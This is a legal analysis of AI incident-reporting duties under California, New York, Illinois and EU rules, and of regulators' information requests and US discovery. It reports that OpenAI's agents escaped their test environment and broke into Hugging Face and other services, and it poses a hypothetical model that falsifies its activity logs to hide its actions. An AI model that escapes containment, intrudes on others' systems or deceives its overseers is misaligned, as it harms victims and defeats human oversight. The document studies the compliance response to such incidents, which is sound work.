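| New York (from 1 January 2027) | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours, to the office in the Department of Financial Services | 23 July, hypothetical |
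| Illinois (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, to the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General | 23 July, hypothetical |
| All three states | Discovering that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 21 July, had there been such a risk |
| EU Code (binds signatories now) | Learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days, to the AI Office | 22 July |
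| EU Code | The same, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days, to the AI Office | 25 July |
| EU Code | The same, for a death | 10 days, to the AI Office | 30 July |
| EU Code | The same, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days, to the AI Office | 4 August |

Of the Code's deadlines, 25 July fits the breach best. The AI Office could not yet enforce the Act then, because its powers over newer models began on 2 August. The Code also calls for an intermediate report at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. If OpenAI had filed on 25 July and the incident was still open, an intermediate report would have been due by 22 August. If the incident ended when the attack did, on 13 July, the final report would have been due by 11 September.

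The AI Act itself requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. A company outside the Code therefore has more room to argue about timing, but no fixed deadline it can rely on.

CSIS contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with those of California and the EU, which vary with severity. But New York's amended Act, like California's, sets a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. Neither Act makes clear whether telling the police within 24 hours replaces the usual report to the state, so a developer should do both.

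### When OpenAI discovered the incident

OpenAI had warnings before 20 July. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's summary of OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

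The June escape could have been an incident in itself, separate from the July attack on Hugging Face. If it met the deception category, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it applied, would have fallen on 30 June, eleven days before the attack. A report would not have forced OpenAI to stop the test, but preparing one might have led senior staff to look at the alert again.

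Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July described an attack by an autonomous agent. Together with OpenAI's own alerts, that description might have given OpenAI enough facts for a "reasonable belief". In that case, New York's deadline would have been 19 July, a day before OpenAI traced the attack. The New York State Senate text joins its two triggers with "or" and does not specify which applies when they fall on different dates. A developer should use the earlier one, because otherwise it could delay the report by delaying its own conclusion, and a court is unlikely to accept that.

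California's trigger is vaguer still. Counsel Stack's copy of the statute gives the developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident", without specifying whether that means discovering the event or realising that it qualifies. An engineer might notice an altered log on 1 March, and the company's lawyers might conclude on 20 March that it amounted to deception. A report filed that day would be on time if the 15 days ran from the lawyers' conclusion, but four days late if they ran from the engineer's discovery.

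### What the authorities have received

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED, but it did not name them. No filing from OpenAI about the breach to Cal OES or the AI Office is public, though OpenAI may still have filed reports. Incident reports to Cal OES are exempt from California's public records law, so the public might never see one.

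Hugging Face, the victim, had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Alabama's attorney general later sent OpenAI a subpoena, and CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that Senator Josh Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions.

California has not published how many incident reports it has received under SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Cal OES must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year from 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no such publication in August. If Cal OES has received only one or two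 incident reports, it will struggle to describe them without revealing which company sent them.

### Stolen weights and a deceptive model

The breach was a borderline case under both sets of rules. Two hypothetical incidents show more clearly how the rules differ. In each incident, a large developer that signed the Code has a model on sale in the EU and all three states.

In the first case, thieves copy the model's weights from the developer's servers, and the developer finds out on 1 March 2027. Nobody is hurt. Under the Code, theft of weights is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer must report to the AI Office by 6 March. The states require no report, because their category for stolen weights applies only if the theft causes death or bodily injury.

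The state definition of catastrophic risk requires the model itself to do something, such as carry out a cyberattack, but here people stole the weights. An attorney general might argue that the weights were worth more than $1 billion, and New York's definition of property includes intangible property. But the developer still has its copy, and New York's Act does not count a fall in the company's share value as damage.

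The states' 24-hour rule has the same gap. If the thieves threaten to use the model to help release a pathogen, that may be an imminent risk of death. But the rule covers only danger from a critical safety incident, and the theft is not one unless someone is injured. The developer should call the police even if the rule doesn't apply.

In the second incident, the developer's engineers use the model to maintain their own software. On 1 March at 9 a.m. they find that it has been turning off its activity logs and writing false entries in their place. The model had access to the servers that hold the weights of more capable models. It caused no harm, and no one was testing it for deception.

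The states would probably require a report, because by hiding its actions on those servers, the model showed that it could have helped to cause a disaster unobserved. The report would be due by 9 a.m. on 4 March in New York and Illinois, and by 16 March in California. The developer would probably not have to report the incident to the AI Office, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm. It might still have to update its model report, which the Code can require after a near miss.

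Small changes to the facts would alter the result. If the model had only hidden a failed software test, the developer could argue that catastrophic risk had not materially increased. If the model had deceived a bank that was using it, the state category would not apply, because it covers only deception of the developer.

The state and EU rules are compatible in both cases, because no law forbids reporting an incident that only another law covers. But a developer that follows only one law's definition will miss a duty under the other.

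### What each report must contain

The states require only four short items, while the Code requires something closer to the findings of an accident investigation.

| Subject | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date of the incident | Start and end dates, or the best estimates |
| Events | A short, plain statement | The chain of events |
| Why it is reportable | Reasons it qualifies | The resulting harm and who suffered it |
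| The model | Whether the incident involved internal use | Which model, and the evidence of its involvement |
| Response | None | What the developer has done or plans to do, and what it recommends to the authorities |
| Cause | None | Analysis of the root cause, including safeguards that failed |
| Earlier signs | None | Patterns found through monitoring, such as near misses |

The developer can leave the last two subjects out of the initial EU report and cover them later. It can also record that it does not yet have certain information.

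Arnold and Llerena argue that the state reports contain too little information to be useful. They list what officials would need to know about the Hugging Face breach, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. The Code's items on causes and earlier signs would cover much of this, but a state report could omit all of it and still comply.

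The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed a common format for reporting AI incidents. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, such as the severity of the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Using the format is voluntary, and it has no deadlines. It is meant for AI incidents of every kind, from biased hiring tools to car crashes.

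The OECD defines an incident by the harm it causes, much as the EU does, and calls events that could plausibly lead to harm "hazards." The hypothetical theft of weights could therefore be recorded as a hazard in the OECD format, even though no state requires a report on it. The format has no fields for internal use, which the states ask about, or for the legal reasons an incident qualifies. It would work as a shared vocabulary for harm and severity, but a developer could not assume that sending a completed OECD form to Cal OES met its legal duty.

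### One reporting process

A developer can use one process for all four laws if it starts at the earliest trigger and fills in each report from a single core record.

The earliest trigger for a reporting deadline is a reasonable suspicion. The Code's deadlines can start when the developer suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved, and New York's can start with a reasonable belief. A developer that starts counting when an engineer or monitoring tool raises a credible alarm will rarely start too late.

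| Time after the alarm | Step |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Record the time, preserve the logs and put one person in charge |
| Within 24 hours | Decide whether anyone is in danger and, if so, call the police or emergency services. Warn any company whose systems the model has entered |
| Within 48 hours | Write the core record. If the incident disrupted critical infrastructure, file it with the AI Office |
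| Within 72 hours | Report to each recipient whose definition the incident arguably meets |
| When important facts change, and at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved | Send the same correction to every recipient |
| Within 60 days of resolution | Send the AI Office a final report and tell the states about any new findings |

The table includes the warning to other companies because the reporting clauses in California and New York require developers to tell governments but not victims. In July, Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, but other victims might not notice an intrusion.

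The five recipients are Cal OES, New York's new office, the two Illinois authorities and the AI Office. If one of the states later accepts a federal standard in place of its own report, the developer can change that state's entry in the list without changing the rest of the process.

The core record should follow the Code's list, which contains nearly everything the states ask for. The developer then needs to add only why the incident meets the state definition and whether it involved internal use. It should send each state a short report with the state's four items, using the same dates and descriptions as the core record. California and New York can pass incident reports to other public bodies, so the developer should assume officials will eventually compare its reports.

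Fast reporting takes effort away from the response, because the engineers best able to explain an incident are usually the ones trying to stop it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report once the incident is over. Existing laws allow something close to this, because the states require so little and the Code accepts an incomplete initial report.

### Too many reports

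Reporting every suspicion could swamp officials, who might then miss an important report. California's complaint against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If OpenAI had reported each loss of control to all five recipients, it would have sent more than 400 reports, not counting corrections.

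Over-reporting can also weaken confidentiality. California's public records exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents. If a company reports an event that turns out not to qualify, someone could argue that the exemption does not apply, though other protections, such as the one for trade secrets, might.

The developer should therefore record every alarm internally but report only those that arguably meet a recipient's definition. If a case is doubtful, it can explain why in the report. The Hugging Face breach would meet this test, but an agent merely trying a blocked website would not. The unreported events would still be in the developer's log if an official asked about them. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise less urgent reports, but that would need a change in the law.

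California may soon widen its definition. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026), the governor's office recommends expanding incident reporting. OpenAI has also asked the state to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring would target the kind of breach Hugging Face suffered.

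A broader definition would make triaging reports more important. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, treats how officials should triage incident information as a question California still has to settle.

### Accounts that do not match

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 loss-of-control incidents when the state sued. No court has tested the claim, and OpenAI may have an innocent explanation, such as counting several escapes in one test as a single incident in public but separately for investigators. Still, the state can use the mismatch to argue that OpenAI played down the problem.

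A core record reduces this risk only if the press office, the safety team and the lawyers answering investigators all take their numbers from it. The record should also define what counts as one incident. If that definition changes, the developer should update both its public and private totals.

Differences in detail are harmless if the developer explains them. The AI Office may receive a full chain of events while Cal OES receives two paragraphs, but the shorter report should not omit a fact that would change its meaning, such as an earlier warning that staff dismissed.

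### Early statements that prove wrong

OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, was about Hugging Face. A week later, the company had updated it to add that the models had broken into four accounts on four other services (Fortune, 2026). If New York's law had applied, OpenAI would have sent its initial report by 23 July, probably without mentioning those four accounts.

An honest mistake of this kind should not lead to a penalty, because the state bans on misleading statements excuse reasonable ones made in good faith. Both laws provide only that a developer "may" file an amended report, so a company could leave the original uncorrected. But if it repeated that account after learning about the other services, it could no longer claim good faith. The developer should treat corrections as compulsory and send them to every recipient on the same day, including recipients whose law makes corrections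 optional.

Careful wording also helps. On 23 July OpenAI could have written, "We have confirmed access to Hugging Face and are still checking other services," which would have remained an accurate account of what it knew that day. If it had written, "The models accessed only Hugging Face," the statement would have been wrong within a week, and a lawyer suing OpenAI could have quoted it.

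## Answering a foreign regulator's request for information

A developer decides what goes into its first incident report, but a regulator can then ask its own questions. The European Commission first did this under the AI Act in August 2026. Most developers of the most capable models are American, and US law restricts sharing some of what the Commission might want to see. Other laws, including China's, may also limit the answer. Some of these laws forbid sharing, others require permission first, and a few only give a company reasons to hesitate.

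### What the Commission asked

The EU AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had already described the requests in an interview on 26 August. She told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with the evaluators' advice, and how developers monitor a model after release.

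More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says these companies were answering questions about safety, which seems to merge the two sets. It also says some recipients were Chinese.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported such incidents to the AI Office. But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. It asked how many incidents had happened, which models caused them and which ones affected Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked how the companies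 had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

A company might object that the Act doesn't cover a model it is still testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face breach. This is a broad reading, since the Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the market. A court may eventually have to settle the question, and until then refusing to answer on this ground would be risky.

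### The Commission's powers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents a developer must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or by other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

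A developer that ignores a request, gives an incomplete or misleading answer, or refuses access to the model risks the same fine under Article 101 as one that refuses to withdraw a model. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 billion.

It is less clear how soon a company that doesn't reply could be fined. Mätzler notes that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company that receives a "simple" request from the AI Office about certain AI systems need not reply but must not mislead, whereas requests about models are binding. Euractiv reports that companies must answer, but that the Commission sends a second request before it fines anyone for silence. So a company that misses the first deadline probably has another chance, and a false answer to the first request carries more risk than a late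 one.

A developer can't refuse a request just because it covers trade secrets. Article 78 requires the Commission to request only what is strictly necessary, protect source code and other confidential business information, and delete the information once the Commission no longer needs it. The information could still leak, so companies have a reason to offer a demonstration before a copy.

### The laws that may limit an answer

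All the limits in the table apply now, except the order in the third row, which the US government has lifted.

| Limit | Effect on an answer to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| US export rules on model weights | No standing control on weights |
| US export rules on sensitive technical information | Require a licence for some details about weapons or hacking |
| US order against foreign access to a named model | Forbids access to the model while the order lasts |
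| Classified test results | Forbids sharing without the government's authorisation |
| Unclassified results under a confidentiality agreement | Permits sharing if the testing institute consents |
| GDPR Article 48 | None, but it limits answers to US authorities |
| China's Data Security Law | Forbids sharing data stored in China without official approval |
| Trade secrets | Only discourages sharing |

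### US export controls

US export rules restrict sending certain goods, software and technical information abroad, and sharing that information with foreign nationals inside the United States. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended these restrictions to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a new rule, effective 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and removed the control on weights. The new rule is mainly about chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced it as a way to stop companies from avoiding chip controls by renting computing power in other countries.

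A developer doesn't normally need a licence to give an EU authority a model's weights. The AI Office is unlikely to ask for them, because its evaluators can test a model through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Technical documents need more care. Most of a model report, such as the architecture and test scores, should need no export licence. But the report must also include random samples of test inputs and outputs, and a sample from a biology test might explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. US rules control some information of that kind. Showing controlled information to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, so the same rules would apply if an EU official read the sample on a screen in San Francisco. If the sample is controlled, the developer would need a licence, or the AI Office would have to accept a version without the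 dangerous details.

The US government can also restrict a particular model at short notice. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reproduces a statement in which the company said the order covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers.

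National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but said it had received no detailed written explanation. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July.

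If the AI Office had asked to test Fable 5 during those weeks, Anthropic could not have given the Office's European staff access without breaking the order. Until 2 August, the Commission could not fine Anthropic for refusing, so the conflict never arose. The order restricted access to the models, but the terms Anthropic published did not stop it from sending documents about them.

A company could try to challenge such an order in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS once advised that providing computing capacity is not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access to chips, apparently because it thought it needed legislation to do so. A developer could argue by analogy that answering a foreign user's prompts isn't an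 export either. But few companies would disobey an order while waiting for a court to rule.

### European access to Mythos and Astra

The Commission's attempts to get access to Anthropic's Mythos models show how long getting access can take without a legal demand. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. POLITICO contacted officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The German agency had not been able to test the model.

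White House officials rejected, on security grounds, Anthropic's plan to give several dozen more organisations access to its Mythos model, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. The European Commission sent officials to San Francisco to negotiate, and in late May Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reports that the two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much of European systems Anthropic could see while ENISA used the model.

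The June order interrupted the talks. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview version while ENISA was cut off. ENISA probably lost an offer of access, since it doesn't seem to have used the model by then.

ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the offer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the access did not include the newer Mythos 5.1. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the British institute hadn't received that version either. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

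ENISA got this access by agreement. It does not enforce the AI Act, and its tests do not show how a company would respond to a demand from the AI Office under Article 92.

### Classified and confidential test results

Developers let government institutes in the United States and Britain test their models for dangerous abilities. If the US government classifies the results of a test of a model's abilities related to nuclear weapons, a company that sends them to EU regulators without authorisation commits a crime. This is the clearest case in which another country's law forbids a complete answer to a regulator's request.

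The Code's exception for national security laws applies to the model report, and Article 91 has no such exception. But the Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 only for intentional or negligent failures, and it would find it awkward to fine one for withholding something that the Code it approved lets the developer leave out of the report. A developer should say that the test took place, name the government that holds the results and describe them as far as the law allows. The Commission could then ask that government directly.

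Many test results are confidential but not classified. A contract with the institute may forbid the developer to share them, but the institute can agree to waive that clause. The developer can also run a similar test itself and send the regulator its own results. A private contract is a weak justification for an incomplete answer, so before signing, developers should ask for an exception that lets them share results with regulators.

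### Personal data and Article 48

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is sometimes cited as an obstacle to cooperation between regulators. Under Article 48, an order from a court or authority outside the EU does not by itself justify handing over personal data. The order must rest on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, or the company must have another ground for the transfer under the GDPR.

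The GDPR's rules on transferring personal data abroad don't limit answers to the AI Office, which is an EU authority. They matter when an American authority asks for information held in Europe. Suppose California's Attorney General investigates an incident and demands the full logs, which include conversations with French users stored in Ireland. The demand alone doesn't justify the transfer, so the developer must find another legal ground. If it sends the logs without one, it risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

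The developer can usually avoid the problem by removing names and other identifying details that the investigation doesn't need. The states' routine incident reports are even less of a problem because none of their four items requires personal data. Article 48 is mostly a reason to prepare logs carefully, but it could create a true conflict if an American authority insisted on knowing who the users were and no ground for the transfer applied. Court orders in lawsuits raise the same question.

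### Data stored in China

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. The EU's AI Office probably counts as such a body, because it investigates companies and its findings can lead to fines. The rule hardly affects an American developer with no servers in China, but it could cover most of the training records and safety tests of a Chinese company that offers its model in Europe.

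The company should ask Beijing for approval as soon as the request arrives. If Beijing approves, there is no conflict. If it refuses or doesn't reply before the Commission's deadline, the company must break one of the two laws. The ordinary Chinese fine is at most 5 million yuan, about €600,000, far below the European maximum. But the Chinese authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence, which is the greater threat for a company based in China.

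The company is unlikely to get much sympathy in Europe if it argues that its home country's law forbids disclosure. In 2024 Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, asked the EU's General Court to suspend a Commission demand for emails stored in China, arguing that Chinese law prevented it from complying. The court's president refused. That dispute concerned subsidies, but a Chinese AI developer would make much the same argument.

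### Redaction under the state laws

California and New York let a developer redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. California's clause is in force now, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither clause names foreign law, so a developer that removes something because of the GDPR or a Chinese rule also needs one of these grounds.

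The gap is small in practice because the state documents consist mainly of descriptions and summaries. A developer can usually write them without including restricted material, such as a user's name, and leaving it out of a summary is not redaction.

These clauses cover only published documents, so they give a developer no right to redact its answer to the AI Office. An unexplained gap could make the answer incomplete under Article 101.

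Redaction can help a foreign regulator find what it wants. The New York State Senate text requires the developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for removal allows, and to keep the full version for five years. California has the same rule. If a published framework notes that the company removed details of a security test, the AI Office knows a fuller text exists and can ask for it.

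### What the states may pass on

The Commission might also try to get a developer's reports from a state. California and New York have different rules about this.

| | California (binds now) | New York (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| What the state may pass on | Incident reports and employees' reports of dangers | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use |
| Recipients | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" |
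| Risks to trade secrets, security and public safety | Officials must "strongly consider" them | The office may consider them |

California's list leaves out foreign governments, so Cal OES has no express authority under SB 53 to send an incident report to the AI Office. New York's wording is looser because the Act doesn't define "governmental entities" and lets its office consider the need to coordinate with other agencies. The office could argue that this wording covers the Commission, but a developer could answer that a state legislature would have mentioned foreign governments if it had meant to include them.

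New York exempts the reports it passes on from its own public records law, but that exemption doesn't bind other governments that receive them. The same is true of a report that California sends to the federal government, where the Freedom of Information Act applies, though that act also protects trade secrets.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with authorities outside the EU if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without such an arrangement, a developer's answer to the Commission should not reach California authorities through official channels, but the developer should still check that the answer is consistent with its public statements.

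### A true conflict or a problem of access

The case for a true conflict starts from the June order. The US government cut off access for every foreign national at once and gave no detailed public reason, so Anthropic could not have kept European access open by planning ahead. The White House had already stopped Anthropic from sharing Mythos with more organisations, and the federal government is hostile to foreign regulation of American AI companies. On this view, the Commission can test a model only as long as the US government tolerates it.

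Documents alone may not be enough. An open letter to EU leaders, signed by the researcher Stuart Russell among others, argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, the letter asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results, and to escalate from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

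Others see access to models as a practical problem. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Daniel Privitera, founder of the Berlin nonprofit KIRA, told POLITICO in April that Europe had no plan for securing access to frontier models, which implies that a plan could help. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, called for agreement on disclosure rules and oversight. Britain's early tests of Mythos show that a foreign government can examine an American model before release when the developer and Washington are willing.

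The second view is more convincing for documents. Most of what the Commission asked for in August and November is unclassified, needs no export licence and concerns the company's own practices. Giving the Commission access to the model is harder. Secure facilities address theft and leaks, but they can't overcome an order that bars foreign nationals. Under Article 92 the Commission could appoint American experts to run the tests, which might satisfy an order like the one in June, but it would still need Washington to let those experts report what they found.

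A developer can keep most requests from becoming conflicts by separating restricted from unrestricted material as soon as a request arrives. It should send everything unrestricted by the deadline, with a list of what it has withheld, the law that restricts each item and the date it requested permission. If a licence is still pending, the developer should ask the AI Office in writing for more time on that item and offer a summary or a supervised test in the meantime.

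## Safety documents in lawsuits: discovery and privilege

A developer that gives a regulator a frank account of a failure may later have to give the same account to people who are suing it. In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand documents, data and sworn answers from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. A demand can cover anything relevant to the dispute, as long as the burden is proportionate. A company can't refuse just because a document is embarrassing or confidential, though a judge can limit who reads it.

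Privilege is the main exception to discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. A related rule, work-product protection, covers documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither covers the underlying facts. If an engineer emails the company's lawyer that a safeguard failed on 3 March, the plaintiffs can't read the email, but they can question the engineer under oath about what happened that day. A company can lose, or "waive", privilege by showing the communication to outsiders.

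### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A company that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting evidence. This duty conflicted with EU data protection law in the copyright case that the New York Times brought against OpenAI in an American court in December 2023. The Times and other news publishers wanted users' ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence of copying, but OpenAI usually erased a conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it.

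In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery in the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI, refused to make the company keep all its output logs. She asked whether it could instead separate the conversations that users wanted deleted, or make them anonymous. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that privacy laws around the world gave them that right. By May it still hadn't told her whether it would take such steps without an order. Wang's order of 13 May, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), required OpenAI to preserve and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if privacy laws might require deletion.

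The order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business customers who used the API, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing anything. The EFF, an American digital rights group, put the number of ChatGPT users at more than 300 million. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that OpenAI did not tell users about the order until 5 June.

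OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused within days. District Judge Sidney Stein then upheld the order on 26 June, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025). Dataconomy's *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that he rejected the argument based on the EU's GDPR and pointed out that OpenAI's terms of service let it keep data for legal reasons. That reasoning would not satisfy a European regulator, because a company can't use its terms of service to remove a user's GDPR rights.

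The two sides settled the dispute over preservation in October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to keep new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

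The one exception was that OpenAI agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites the publishers had named, wherever the users were. Two of the listed web addresses are Spanish and two are British. OpenAI's public update later that month was slightly too broad because it said the company no longer had to keep European conversations indefinitely, without mentioning these accounts.

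### Was it a true conflict?

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a company must erase personal data on request in many situations, including when it no longer needs the data for its original purpose. One exception applies when a legal obligation requires the company to keep the data, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law. Another applies when keeping the data is necessary for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims", and it doesn't specify where the claims must be brought.

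*OpenAI and the cross border data dilemma*, an article by the law firm Kennedys, argues that the conflict is real. It notes that European data protection authorities have not settled whether the exception for legal claims covers foreign lawsuits, especially when the user is not a party. Campbell, in a law review article, calls the position a "catch-22" because OpenAI could not plausibly say it had collected the conversations in anticipation of litigation.

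The wording favours OpenAI more than these writers acknowledge. The drafters limited one exception to European law but not the other, which suggests that the other covers foreign claims. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities also accepted that a similar exception, for sending data abroad, can cover American pre-trial discovery.

Kennedys also relies on Article 48, under which a foreign court order cannot by itself justify a transfer. But Article 48 concerns orders to "transfer or disclose" personal data, as quoted in the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), and Wang had ordered OpenAI to keep the data.

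OpenAI would have had difficulty showing that keeping all the conversations was "necessary". It could defend keeping those in which ChatGPT might have reproduced a news article, but hardly a French user's deleted questions about a medical problem, and most of the logs probably had as little to do with journalism. Erasing these unrelated conversations would have disobeyed the court, and keeping them probably breached Article 17. For that data, the order and EU law were therefore probably in true conflict from 13 May to 26 September 2025. When asked whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI did not answer directly in public. It said that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not match its privacy standards.

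The settlement shows that a narrower order was possible. OpenAI could separate European conversations from the rest, and the publishers were willing to give up most of the European ones. A company that offers to separate them at the first hearing has a better chance of avoiding the conflict.

### Foreign laws that forbid handing over evidence

Some countries go further than the GDPR and forbid companies to give evidence to foreign courts. American judges don't treat these bans as binding. The leading case is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), which followed the crash of a French-built light aircraft in Iowa. The manufacturers, both owned by the French state, refused to provide documents held in France. They argued that a French criminal law banned disclosure and that the plaintiffs should use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which courts in one country ask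 courts in another for evidence.

The US Supreme Court held that American courts could use the treaty but didn't have to try it first. It added that a foreign ban does not take away a court's power to order a company to produce evidence, even when producing it would break the foreign law. A judge should weigh five factors:

- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
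- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether the plaintiffs can get the information another way
- how much refusing would harm important American interests, and how much complying would harm those of the other country

Suppose a developer's model attacks the systems of a hospital in Ohio, and the hospital sues the developer and demands the model's activity logs, which are stored in Dublin. The logs are central to the case, and only the developer has them. The hospital would probably get the logs from the 48 hours around the attack, but the developer could more easily resist a request for every log from the past year, including those of French users who have nothing to do with the hospital.

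Two of the factors weigh against the OpenAI order, since it covered every deleted log and the court could have considered a sample. Kennedys notes that the court made no detailed analysis of this kind. But the factors come from a case about producing documents, and storing data securely is less intrusive than giving it to an opponent. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

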